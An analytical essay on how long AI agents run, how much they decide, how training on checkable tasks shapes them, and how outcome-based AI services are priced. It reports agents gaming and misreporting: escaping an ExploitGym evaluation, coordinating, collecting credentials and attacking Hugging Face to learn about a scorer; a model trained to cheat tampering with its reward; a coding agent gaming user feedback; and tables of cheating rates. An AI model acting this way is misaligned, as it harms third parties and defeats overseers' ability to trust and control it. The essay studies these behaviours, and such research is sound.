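*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

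Run length rose over a few months, but only for a small minority of turns. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, and only one turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people came back from their holidays with more tightly defined work.

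The increase was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious requests and improvements to the product all contributed. Faster models, and agents that split work among several helpers, would instead have shortened turns.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The figures don't conflict, since an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would do five hours of human work in about 43 minutes. Data from Anthropic's own staff support the conclusion better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell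 from 5.4 to 3.3.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who have run 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for problems.

About a fifth of interruptions happened because the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements, not because the agent was failing. If OpenAI's researchers interrupt for similar reasons, some of the tasks that agents didn't finish alone were going well.

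### Who decides what counts as done

An agent can work for a long time while deciding very little about its goal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

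A task's footprint depends most on the decision about what counts as done. The classifier groups this decision with the rest of the planning, so the share that people make may be higher or lower than 70%.

Each prompt set off about ten actions on average. The average was about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Chains of action therefore tended to be longer when users delegated more of the planning or execution. But experts' prompts also set off more actions than novices' did, about 12 compared with about five. Experts may give clearer instructions that Claude can follow for longer, which would lengthen a run without giving Claude a wider goal.

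The study covers only interactive sessions, where a person is present to make decisions. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, and people presumably make fewer decisions while those agents run. In OpenAI's September figures, though, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that its researchers' agents wrote, which also suggests that people do most of the planning.

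Anthropic's broader measure of delegation is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI instead measures the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Claude's share could rise because agents succeed more often or because people give them more to do. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, and tested the repair. It then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair, so a person decided whether Claude's work would affect anything outside the workspace.

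### Outside effects in a million tool calls

Anthropic's February study also looked at what agents do to the outside world. It sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from the company's public programming interface, which thousands of customers use to build agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

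Claude classified each call by reading the instructions and the conversation so far, then judging whether a person was involved, whether safeguards were in place and whether anyone could undo the action. Anthropic checked these classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' records. Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes marked a human as involved when there was none, so 73% is best read as an upper limit. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see.

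Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic can't tell whether a cryptocurrency trade went through or was part of a simulation, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People may therefore be watching least closely during long jobs, although even writing a compiler can be self-contained.

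The share of irreversible actions is hard to interpret because Anthropic counted calls rather than tasks. An agent that ends every task by emailing a customer, after 124 searches and edits, has an irreversible share of 0.8%. If its tasks grow to 249 other calls before the email, the share falls to 0.4%, though it still sends one email per task. Longer tasks could therefore make agents look more contained even if each task has the same irreversible effects.

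Irreversible actions also differ from actions with outside effects. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar has an outside effect, but the agent can move it back. Permanently deleting the only copy of a file in the agent's own workspace is irreversible but changes nothing outside. The true share of calls with outside effects could be well above 0.8%.

None of these figures measures causal footprints. Anthropic found that the most autonomous uses included agents that trade cryptocurrency for profit and agents that send meeting reminders. Both affect the outside world, but the trading agent's goal depends on far more of it.

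A single sample can't show whether irreversible actions are becoming more common, but a trend in the June study bears on the question indirectly. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Deploying software can change systems that other people rely on, so the rise in operating work may mean more outside effects. But that category also includes running a program on one's own computer, and Anthropic couldn't observe what happened after a session ended. It counted a session as a verified success if there was evidence such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's confirmation.

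Even a small and shrinking share can amount to many actions when use grows quickly. The 0.8% in Anthropic's sample comes to about 8,000 calls. If total calls grew tenfold while the irreversible share halved, the number of irreversible actions would still grow fivefold. Growth on that scale is plausible. The value of the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, although part of the increase came from a shift to more expensive models.

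## What training on checkable tasks teaches agents to act on

Agents bring habits from training to their work, and AI companies now do much of that training on closed tasks, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a task several times, an automatic check such as a test suite or proof checker scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.

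In a common version of the method, an attempt's credit is its score minus the average score of its group. Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug, a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and two attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so every action in the two passing attempts gets a credit of +0.75, and every action in the other six gets −0.25. This doesn't require working out what the passing attempts did right. If all eight fail, each score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

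Training like this takes an enormous number of scores, so the check has to be quick and cheap. It also helps if every attempt starts from the same state. A developer can copy a folder of code ten thousand times, but can't show an advert to the same public twice under the same conditions, because some people will have already seen it. For these reasons, the method suits closed tasks well but not most outcome-judged tasks.

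### Twelve rounds a year

An agent learns in rounds. In each round, it acts, the result comes in, and training adjusts it. A year has room for 8,760 successive rounds if each result takes an hour, 12 if it takes a month, and four if it takes 90 days, as in the budgeting app's campaign. A skill that takes 500 rounds to learn would take about three weeks with hourly results and almost 42 years with monthly ones.

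Running more campaigns at once doesn't solve this. A company could launch 10,000 on the same day and learn a lot from the results, but they would all come from the same version of the agent. It could also update the agent daily by starting a new batch every day before the last one finished, but each update would correct the mistakes of a version that was already a month out of date.

Late rewards also make it hard to tell which action led to them. Even in the bug example, every action in a passing attempt gets the same +0.75, including the pointless ones, so it takes many attempts to separate the useful actions from the rest. If a coding choice raises the pass rate from 50% to 90%, the difference would show up after about 20 attempts with it and 20 without it. But if a better headline raises a campaign's chance of reaching its target from 50% to 52%, telling that effect from luck would take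 almost 10,000 campaigns with each headline.

Part of that difficulty comes from the width of the footprint and would remain even if there were no delay, because everything else that affects the sign-ups adds noise to the result. Even in live auctions, an agent would need many bids to learn whether it was bidding well or the other bidders were careless.

### Ways round the delay

Developers can simulate the wait, as Vending-Bench does with its year of trading, and they can also simulate the people. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described how it made training data for its model Kimi K2. Language models played users with different styles of talking, other software simulated the tools, and the company kept only the runs that met the task's criteria.

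When an agent trains with simulated customers, its reward still depends only on what happens inside a computer, because no real customer can change the score. But an agent that trains on a simulated shop practises dealing with something that behaves like a supplier. If a false statement gets it a better price, rewarding it for its final balance will make false statements more likely.

Another way is to have a language model score the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Moonshot used this for tasks that have no automatic check, such as creative writing. A rubric for the app's campaign might include whether the plan fits the budget and names its audience, and the model would return a score within minutes. The reward then depends on the rubric and the model, a basis about as narrow as a test suite. But unlike a test suite's result, the model's score depends partly on wording,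 so the agent may learn to make its work sound good.

Early proxies replace a late result with a prediction of it. A developer could train a second model on past campaigns to estimate a new campaign's chance of success at any stage, then reward the agent for each change in the estimate:

*r*ₜ = *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the work after *t* steps, *V* is the estimated chance of success, and *r*ₜ is the reward for the next step. If the estimate starts at 40%, rises to 48% when the agent rewrites the sign-up page and falls to 45% when it picks a dull picture, the rewards are +8 and −3 percentage points. The rewards add up to the total change in the estimate, so the agent gets credit for each step without a 90-day wait.

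No customer can affect the reward while the agent trains, as with the predicted clicks that Everitt and colleagues proposed. If the developer keeps updating the second model with new sales figures, the market affects the reward again, but only as quickly as the model is updated.

Live training on users widens the reward, because it then depends on how real people respond. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described in September 2025 how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It rewarded the model when a user accepted a suggestion and penalized it when a user rejected one, and a new version reached users after about two hours. In March 2026 the company described similar training for its coding agent, Composer, with a new version about every five hours. That pace would allow about 1,750 rounds of training a year.

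Composer soon learned to protect that score by asking the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor had to adjust the reward. The incident was harmless, but the model had changed how it treated people because their reactions set its reward. The rounds stay short only because Cursor measures early reactions, and a programmer who accepts an edit within a second may not find the fault in it until a month later.

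None of these methods rewards an agent for what a market does over several months. So if agents are acquiring goals with very wide causal footprints, direct reward for delayed outcomes is probably not yet the main cause.

### Which goals come along with the skills

Agents have nevertheless become good at tasks that take far longer than most feedback loops in training. In a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo expected something like this. He thought developers would train AIs to reason well on tasks with short feedback loops, and that the AIs would then use the same skills on long tasks in the real world.

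Ngo argued that the goals of the training tasks need not carry over to longer tasks. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years, so an AI trained on the short version has no obvious long version to adopt. But in all its training tasks, the AI did well by following someone's instructions, so he expected a general motive to follow instructions to carry over. People learn new jobs this way, working out from a few words what their employer wants, including things that nobody can easily measure.

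It also seemed more natural to him for the model's goals to form around what people ask for than around the reward, because during training the model sees the instructions but need not see the reward.

Christiano replied that the goal "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" fits the same training equally well, and that an AI with this goal scores higher wherever it can fool the rater. Ngo accepted that such cases count against his view, but he expected models to be bad at fooling people for most of their training.

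Christiano also doubted that the gap between training and long tasks would stay wide. Training that works for tasks from one second to one month covers six orders of magnitude, and getting to two years takes only about one more. Very short versions of valuable tasks are often useless, and the useful versions involve preparing for the future and gaining influence that can serve many purposes. An AI trained on them would therefore have practised most of what a longer goal requires. He gave close to a 50% chance that long-term consequences would be too expensive to train on.

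Neither of them doubted that skills could transfer, but they disagreed about whether obedience or score-seeking comes with the skills. Researchers can now test part of this disagreement. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.

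They then counted how often each copy used the style. If the first copy uses it in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. They measured this gap at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader stayed small.

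The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what graders reward affected its honesty far more in the late version than in the early one.

This is evidence against Ngo's prediction for at least one training run, though o3 is now an old model and safety training might have changed the result. It doesn't show that the model had acquired a goal with a wide footprint, since a grader is a very small part of the world. But the grader is outside the folder where the agent works, so an agent that aims for a good grade may have a reason to act outside that folder.

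### Agents that left an evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents that should have worked alone got out of their isolated environments, communicated with one another, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

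The agents were apparently trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way, so they looked for information about the scorer.

The agents were wrong about this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, and that the agents' actions did not raise their scores. The real footprint of each task was tiny, but the agents acted on one they had inferred, which included a judge who would read the record of their work. Even if designers close a task off from the outside, an agent that thinks something outside determines its score still has a reason to try to reach it.

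OpenAI describes the main driver a little differently, as cheating by looking up solutions online. In both accounts, many agents kept going long after they had the answer because of their ideas about the scorer.

Length also mattered, specifically the length of the agents' effort. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no solution. They made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that did an extremely large amount of reasoning were responsible for most of the incident. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task runs out of permitted things to try, and is then likely to try something it wasn't permitted to do.

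Training can make this worse. If all eight attempts at an impossible task fail honestly, the model learns nothing. If one cheats and passes, the average score is 0.125, so the cheating attempt gets a credit of +0.875 and the seven honest ones get −0.125 each. The method can only reward cheating on an impossible task. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the incident. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during the run and that training had reinforced them.

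Concern for their own scores doesn't explain everything the agents did. Wijk and colleagues describe how some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Some stopped thinking about their tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to what the classic argument about power-seeking predicts, except that the goal was a test score. Other agents called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

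In the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

A task can also be open to the outside world without the agent knowing. Anthropic found four incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had connected Claude to the open internet by mistake. These incidents are weaker evidence of what the model was aiming for, because it had been told that nothing outside was real.

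### A model trained where cheating pays

The incidents alone can't show that training on checkable tasks caused the behaviour. An Anthropic experiment gives stronger evidence because it compares one model before and after such training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments where they knew a model could cheat. They called the trained model Hacker-Opus.

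In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. Learning to cheat on closed tasks was therefore enough to make this model act far outside other closed tasks.

However, Hacker-Opus seemed to behave well when there was no clear grader. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to get reward beyond the current episode, the kind of goal that worried Carlsmith. The model's outside effects in the simulations were large, but it appears to have been optimizing for a high score on the current task.

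An earlier Anthropic experiment was more alarming, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Researchers gave a model hints about how to trick its reward system and trained it on real programming tasks, and the model went on to deceive and sabotage more generally. So nobody can yet count on the goal staying as narrow as it did in Hacker-Opus. Hacker-Opus may also have wider goals that the tests missed. Its makers say its misalignment is very hard to notice in ordinary evaluations.

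### Whether capable agents have to cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published evidence against the argument that the most capable agents should cheat most because long tasks require persistence and persistent agents reach outside their tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, cheated in 0.8% of runs.

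Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the ranking.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The newer Opus cheated less than a third as often as its predecessor. Evidently, a model can be good at ordinary tasks without being prone to cheating.

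Some of the gap could come from capability, because cheating is less useful on a task the model can do honestly. Suppose two models cheat only on tasks they can't otherwise finish, and on 80% of those. If one is stuck on 1% of the tasks and the other on 78.5%, their cheating rates will be 0.8% and 62.8%, the same as the extremes in the table. Gemini 3.8 Flash is unlikely to have been stuck on more than three quarters of a set of ordinary tasks, so capability probably isn't the whole explanation. Still, a low cheating rate on manageable tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on an impossible one, and the July incident centred on impossible tasks.

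Gray Swan also counts harmful actions other than reaching outside. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent can do that without looking elsewhere for its score, so the table doesn't give the rate of the behaviour seen in July.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a September test in which an earlier version of Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, and every action was simulated. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the later version, or Astra may behave well on office errands but badly in cybersecurity tests. Until someone puts the same version through both tests, the low rate on office errands is only weak evidence that OpenAI has made Astra more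 capable without making it more likely to act outside its task.

The conditions a model runs under affect its behavior at least as much as the model itself does. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product could reduce the tendency to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, found that strict instructions with explicit penalties cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Instructions, rather than ability, thus accounted for most of the cheating. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online towards probing the test's own systems.

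OpenAI is now also changing what it rewards by extending its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders give credit for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An honest attempt at an impossible task could then score above zero, though the reward would still depend only on a grader.

However, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that does whatever it believes the grader rewards will stop cheating once it believes graders punish cheating. It will then do well on a test like Gray Swan's for the same reason that Hacker-Opus did badly. Its behaviour would differ from that of a model that avoids cheating whatever the grader rewards only where it thinks nobody is grading, or where it thinks it can tamper with the grader.

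Harm can also grow while the rate of cheating stays low. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could get worse as models improve, even if they cheat no more often, because better models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. If a new model cheats a fifth as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage doubles.

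## Which kind of long task buyers pay for

Training on delayed results is slow and noisy, so a developer has little reason to pay for it unless customers want agents that deliver such results. Customers might want agents to run whole companies for them, or they might prefer to run the companies themselves and have agents produce ever larger amounts of finished code, drawings and reports. Both kinds of customer would pay for agents that can do longer tasks, but only those who hand over the running of a company would pay for agents that pursue goals with a wide causal footprint.

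### Two forecasts of demand

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects buyers to want services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. The forum LessWrong defines a service in this sense as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler argues that military and economic competition don't in themselves require agents with open-ended goals. Buyers care about how good, reliable and cheap a service is, and they want it finished without undue delay. Pressure to cut costs would also weed out systems that spend effort on anything beyond the task, such as gathering resources for later.

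He applies this even to enormous projects. He thinks nobody trying to cure cancer would treat the whole project as one task for one system, because it consists of very different jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, dividing up money and reviewing proposals. The law requires human oversight for many of these.

Drexler expects AI to take over decisions that depend on speed, like missile guidance and financial trading. But he thinks people will keep making strategic decisions, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a list of excellent options, and even a leader in a hurry can pick from a list. American nuclear strategy took decades to plan, although it allows for a response within minutes.

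The pseudonymous writer Gwern expects the opposite in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that buyers would rather be driven to their destination than given good directions. A person who has to approve each step also becomes the slowest part of the process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the program can at most make those decisions twice as fast. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects buyers to prefer agents that act unless those agents are considerably worse.

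These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Being driven somewhere is a bounded service, and driving a car is one of Drexler's examples. A driverless taxi acts on the world all day, but each ride is soon over and the passenger knows immediately whether it worked. An agent that acts has more outside effects than one that advises, but it doesn't need a goal that depends on much of the world.

The real conflict is over another of Gwern's examples, the "money pump" that investors would prefer to advice about shares. Its success depends on what every other trader does. Drexler describes a similar system as a danger. An AI given internet access and told to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts might bet against a company and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. He claims only that buyers can get most of what they want without such a system, not that nobody would want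 one.

Drexler also recognizes that competition could undermine his forecast. Suppose a client would gain $100,000 by following a plan, and has a 50% chance of following it after an honest explanation but a 90% chance after a frightening one. An adviser rewarded with the client's expected gain would get $50,000 for the honest explanation and $90,000 for the frightening one. Drexler would instead reward the adviser for how well the plan works *if* the client follows it. That reward is $100,000 either way, so the adviser gains nothing by frightening the client. But when several advisers compete for customers, the most appealing advice may sell best even if it is harmful. The adviser's success would then depend on what it can make people believe, even though advice is a bounded service.

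### Paying for results when luck matters

Economists have studied a version of this choice for decades, with human sellers. A buyer can pay a fixed fee, a share of the result, or some of each. In a standard model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, the best share is

*b* = 1/(1 + *rcσ*²)

Here *r* is how much the seller dislikes risk, *c* is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises, and *σ*² is the variance in the result due to luck.

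The formula balances effort against risk. If the seller's effort is *e*, the result is *e* plus luck, and the effort costs the seller ½*ce*². A seller who keeps a share *b* will work until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which happens at *e* = *b*/*c*. But a larger share also makes the seller's income depend more on luck, and for this the buyer has to pay compensation of ½*rb*²*σ*². Together the two sides gain

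*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − ½*rb*²*σ*²

and this is largest when *b* has the value in the formula.

Suppose *r* times *c* is 0.25. If the luck has a variance of 1, the seller should get 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80% of the result. If the variance is 16, the share falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and a fixed fee makes up the rest.

A wider footprint usually means that luck affects the result more. If every outside influence adds an independent variance of 1, the best share is 80% for a result with one such influence and 20% for a result with 16. The budgeting app's campaign could easily have 16. The company could remove some of the luck by comparing sign-ups with those in a similar city where it didn't advertise, but this cancels only the influences common to both cities. On this model, the company should pay for the campaign mostly with a fee.

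The evidence on human pay doesn't fit the model well. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected studies of whether pay depends less on results in riskier settings. Of 11 studies of executives, three found that it depends less on results, three found that it depends more and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for part of the crop, found that they keep a larger part where returns are riskier. Of five studies of franchising, where a shop's manager earns a living from its profits, three found more franchising in riskier trades and none found less.

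Prendergast explains this with the example of a construction company that has projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions itself and pays its Canadian manager a salary with a small bonus. It has little idea what the manager in Armenia should be doing, so watching whether that manager is busy wouldn't help. Instead, it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties the pay to profits.

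In his model, the manager knows which of several projects will pay best and the company doesn't. If there are two projects, and their payoffs vary independently with a standard deviation of *σ*, the better one is worth *σ*/√π, or about 0.56*σ*, more on average than one chosen blindly. Suppose measuring results costs $5,000 more than checking the manager's work. Leaving aside a small term for the manager's own tastes, the company gains by delegating the choice and paying by results once *σ* is above about $8,900. With three projects, the threshold falls to about $5,900, so complicated jobs also favour payment by results. When uncertainty is moderate, the company may do best to rule out the least promising projects, let the manager choose among the rest, and still pay for work instead of results.

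In both models *σ* stands for uncertainty, but of different kinds. In Holmström and Milgrom's model it is luck the seller can't foresee, and in Prendergast's it is something the seller knows and the buyer doesn't. A wide footprint can bring either kind. Nobody can plan for a data leak on the 60th day of a campaign, so the chance of one is a reason to pay a fee. An experienced marketer may know which customers respond to which adverts, and that is a reason to delegate and pay for sign-ups. Whether a wide footprint favours payment by results therefore depends on how much better the seller understands the outside world than the buyer does.

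How much buyers should pay by results also depends on how easily the measure can be distorted. Prendergast gives the example of a surgeon who may avoid the riskiest patients because his pay depends on how many survive. Colleagues would probably notice this with appendix operations but not with experimental surgery. In one version of Prendergast's model, each unit of real effort moves the measured result by an amount that has a mean of 1 and a variance of *s*², and only the seller knows the amount. The best share of the measured result to pay the seller is then 1/(1 + *s*²), even if the seller doesn't mind risk. If measures get easier to distort as settings become more uncertain, Prendergast's conclusion can reverse, with less pay by results in uncertain settings.

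### A seller with thousands of clients

An AI company and a construction manager can bear different amounts of risk. Suppose an AI company charges 99 cents for every customer-service case its agent resolves, and the agent has a 60% chance of resolving each of 10,000 cases. The company expects to earn $5,940, and if the cases are independent, its income will typically differ from that by about $50. An advertising agency with a 60% chance of a single $9,900 bonus also expects $5,940, but its income will typically differ from that by about $4,850.

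The agency could get the same protection by running 10,000 campaigns for different clients. An AI company might well do that. It could then behave as if *r* were close to zero, which would bring the best share in Holmström and Milgrom's model close to 100%. Their argument against paying for outcomes is therefore much weaker for a large AI vendor than for a single marketer.

Pooling doesn't protect the vendor from events that affect all its clients at once, such as a recession or a faulty update to the model. If a tenth of the variance in the campaign bonuses came from shared causes, the vendor's income would typically differ from what it expected by about 26%, however many clients it had. Thousands of copies of one agent may make the same mistake in the same week, whereas an independent marketer's mistakes affect a few clients.

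Prendergast's assumption that the seller knows more fits AI vendors only in part. A vendor that handles support for thousands of companies may know better than any of them which reply settles a billing complaint, but it won't know that the budgeting app is about to double its price. The client also controls much of what decides the result, so a vendor paid per sign-up will lose money if the client's sign-up page breaks. The vendor can protect itself by charging for an outcome that doesn't depend on the page, such as clicks on the advert, or by asking for control of the page. Payment for wide outcomes therefore gives vendors a commercial reason to ask for wider permissions for their agents.

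An AI agent's work is also unusually easy to inspect, because software can record every action. In Prendergast's model, the cheaper inspection is, the more uncertainty there must be before payment by results becomes worthwhile. A client with a complete log could see what the agent did to promote the app, but not whether something else would have worked better.

### What vendors charge for

AI companies' announced prices range from charges for access to charges that depend on what third parties do. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation and added a price per action the next year. Riskified, which uses machine learning to screen online orders for fraud, charges a fee for the orders it approves and refunds the shop if an approved order turns out to be fraudulent.

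| What the buyer pays for | Example | What the payment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Access | GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant: $19 per user per month for businesses in 2023 | The number of users |
| Work done | Agentforce: 10 cents per action from 2025 | How much the buyer uses it |
| A resolved case | Intercom's Fin: 99 cents from 2023 | Whether one customer is satisfied or stops asking |
| A resolved case, a sale or a cancellation that a customer takes back | Sierra: prices agreed with each client | What one customer decides |
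| An approved order, with a refund for fraud | Riskified: a fee on each order | Whether the real cardholder later disputes the payment |

A resolved case is very close to what the agent controls. The customer is already in the conversation, the agent writes half of it, and the outcome is usually known within hours or days. Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A customer who gives up in frustration can therefore earn the vendor the same 99 cents as a satisfied one. Like Prendergast's surgeon, an agent could improve its score without helping anyone, in this case by making it hard to reach a human. The client can check for this by counting how many customers come back with the same problem.

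Persuading a customer not to cancel depends on more factors, including the price of the service and what rivals offer. Buyers also pay the vendor directly for changing someone's mind. But the outcome is still one person's decision, made soon after a conversation with the agent.

Riskified's refund depends on a wider range of things than any other entry in the table, including whether a stranger stole the card and whether the cardholder notices, which may take weeks. The arrangement can work because Riskified judges very many small orders and can't easily alter a bank's record of a disputed payment. It could still protect itself by rejecting orders it is unsure about, including some from honest shoppers.

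The sellers that charge for outcomes do so for short tasks, such as answering a billing question, which might take a person ten minutes, or checking an order, which might take less than one. Coding agents can complete tasks that take people a day or more, and they are mostly sold by subscription or usage. If longer tasks naturally led to wider goals, prices for the longest tasks should be the most likely to depend on outside events, but in these examples they are the least likely.

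Part of the reason is practical. A support team closes thousands of similar cases a month, so buyer and seller can agree on what counts as a closed case and how many there were. No two large software projects are alike, and the two sides could argue for months about whether one had succeeded. Results still matter when the vendor charges per user, because a company that sees no benefit from its subscription will eventually cancel it. The vendor's income then depends on a delayed and rather vague outcome, even though the agent's task may end when the tests pass.

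### Two samples of paid work

Two benchmarks published in the autumn of 2025 took their tasks from paid jobs, so they give examples of the work itself, while price lists show only how buyers pay for it. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, from lawyers to nurses, and its tasks include producing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a care plan. The tasks take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the AI's is better, worse or about as good.

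The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture, video editing, game development and data analysis. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

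At launch, the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2. These models are about a year older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the scores are better evidence about the tasks than about what agents can do now.

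Length alone can't explain the gap. If success falls with length as in METR's formula with a *β* of 1, a model with a 47.6% chance of completing a seven-hour task would still complete about 36% of tasks at the median length of the freelance projects, and about 18% at the average length. The freelance work also needs more kinds of files and software, and a client may reject a whole video because of one bad scene.

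The width of the footprint can't either, since it is small in both cases. Each time, someone judges a finished file. An architect's drawing passes or fails without a builder using it, and an animated advert doesn't have to sell anything. GDPval gives the model everything it needs at the start and allows no discussion with the client. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to a client or working in a team. The designers had good practical reasons for these choices, but the samples therefore contain almost no work judged by its outcome.

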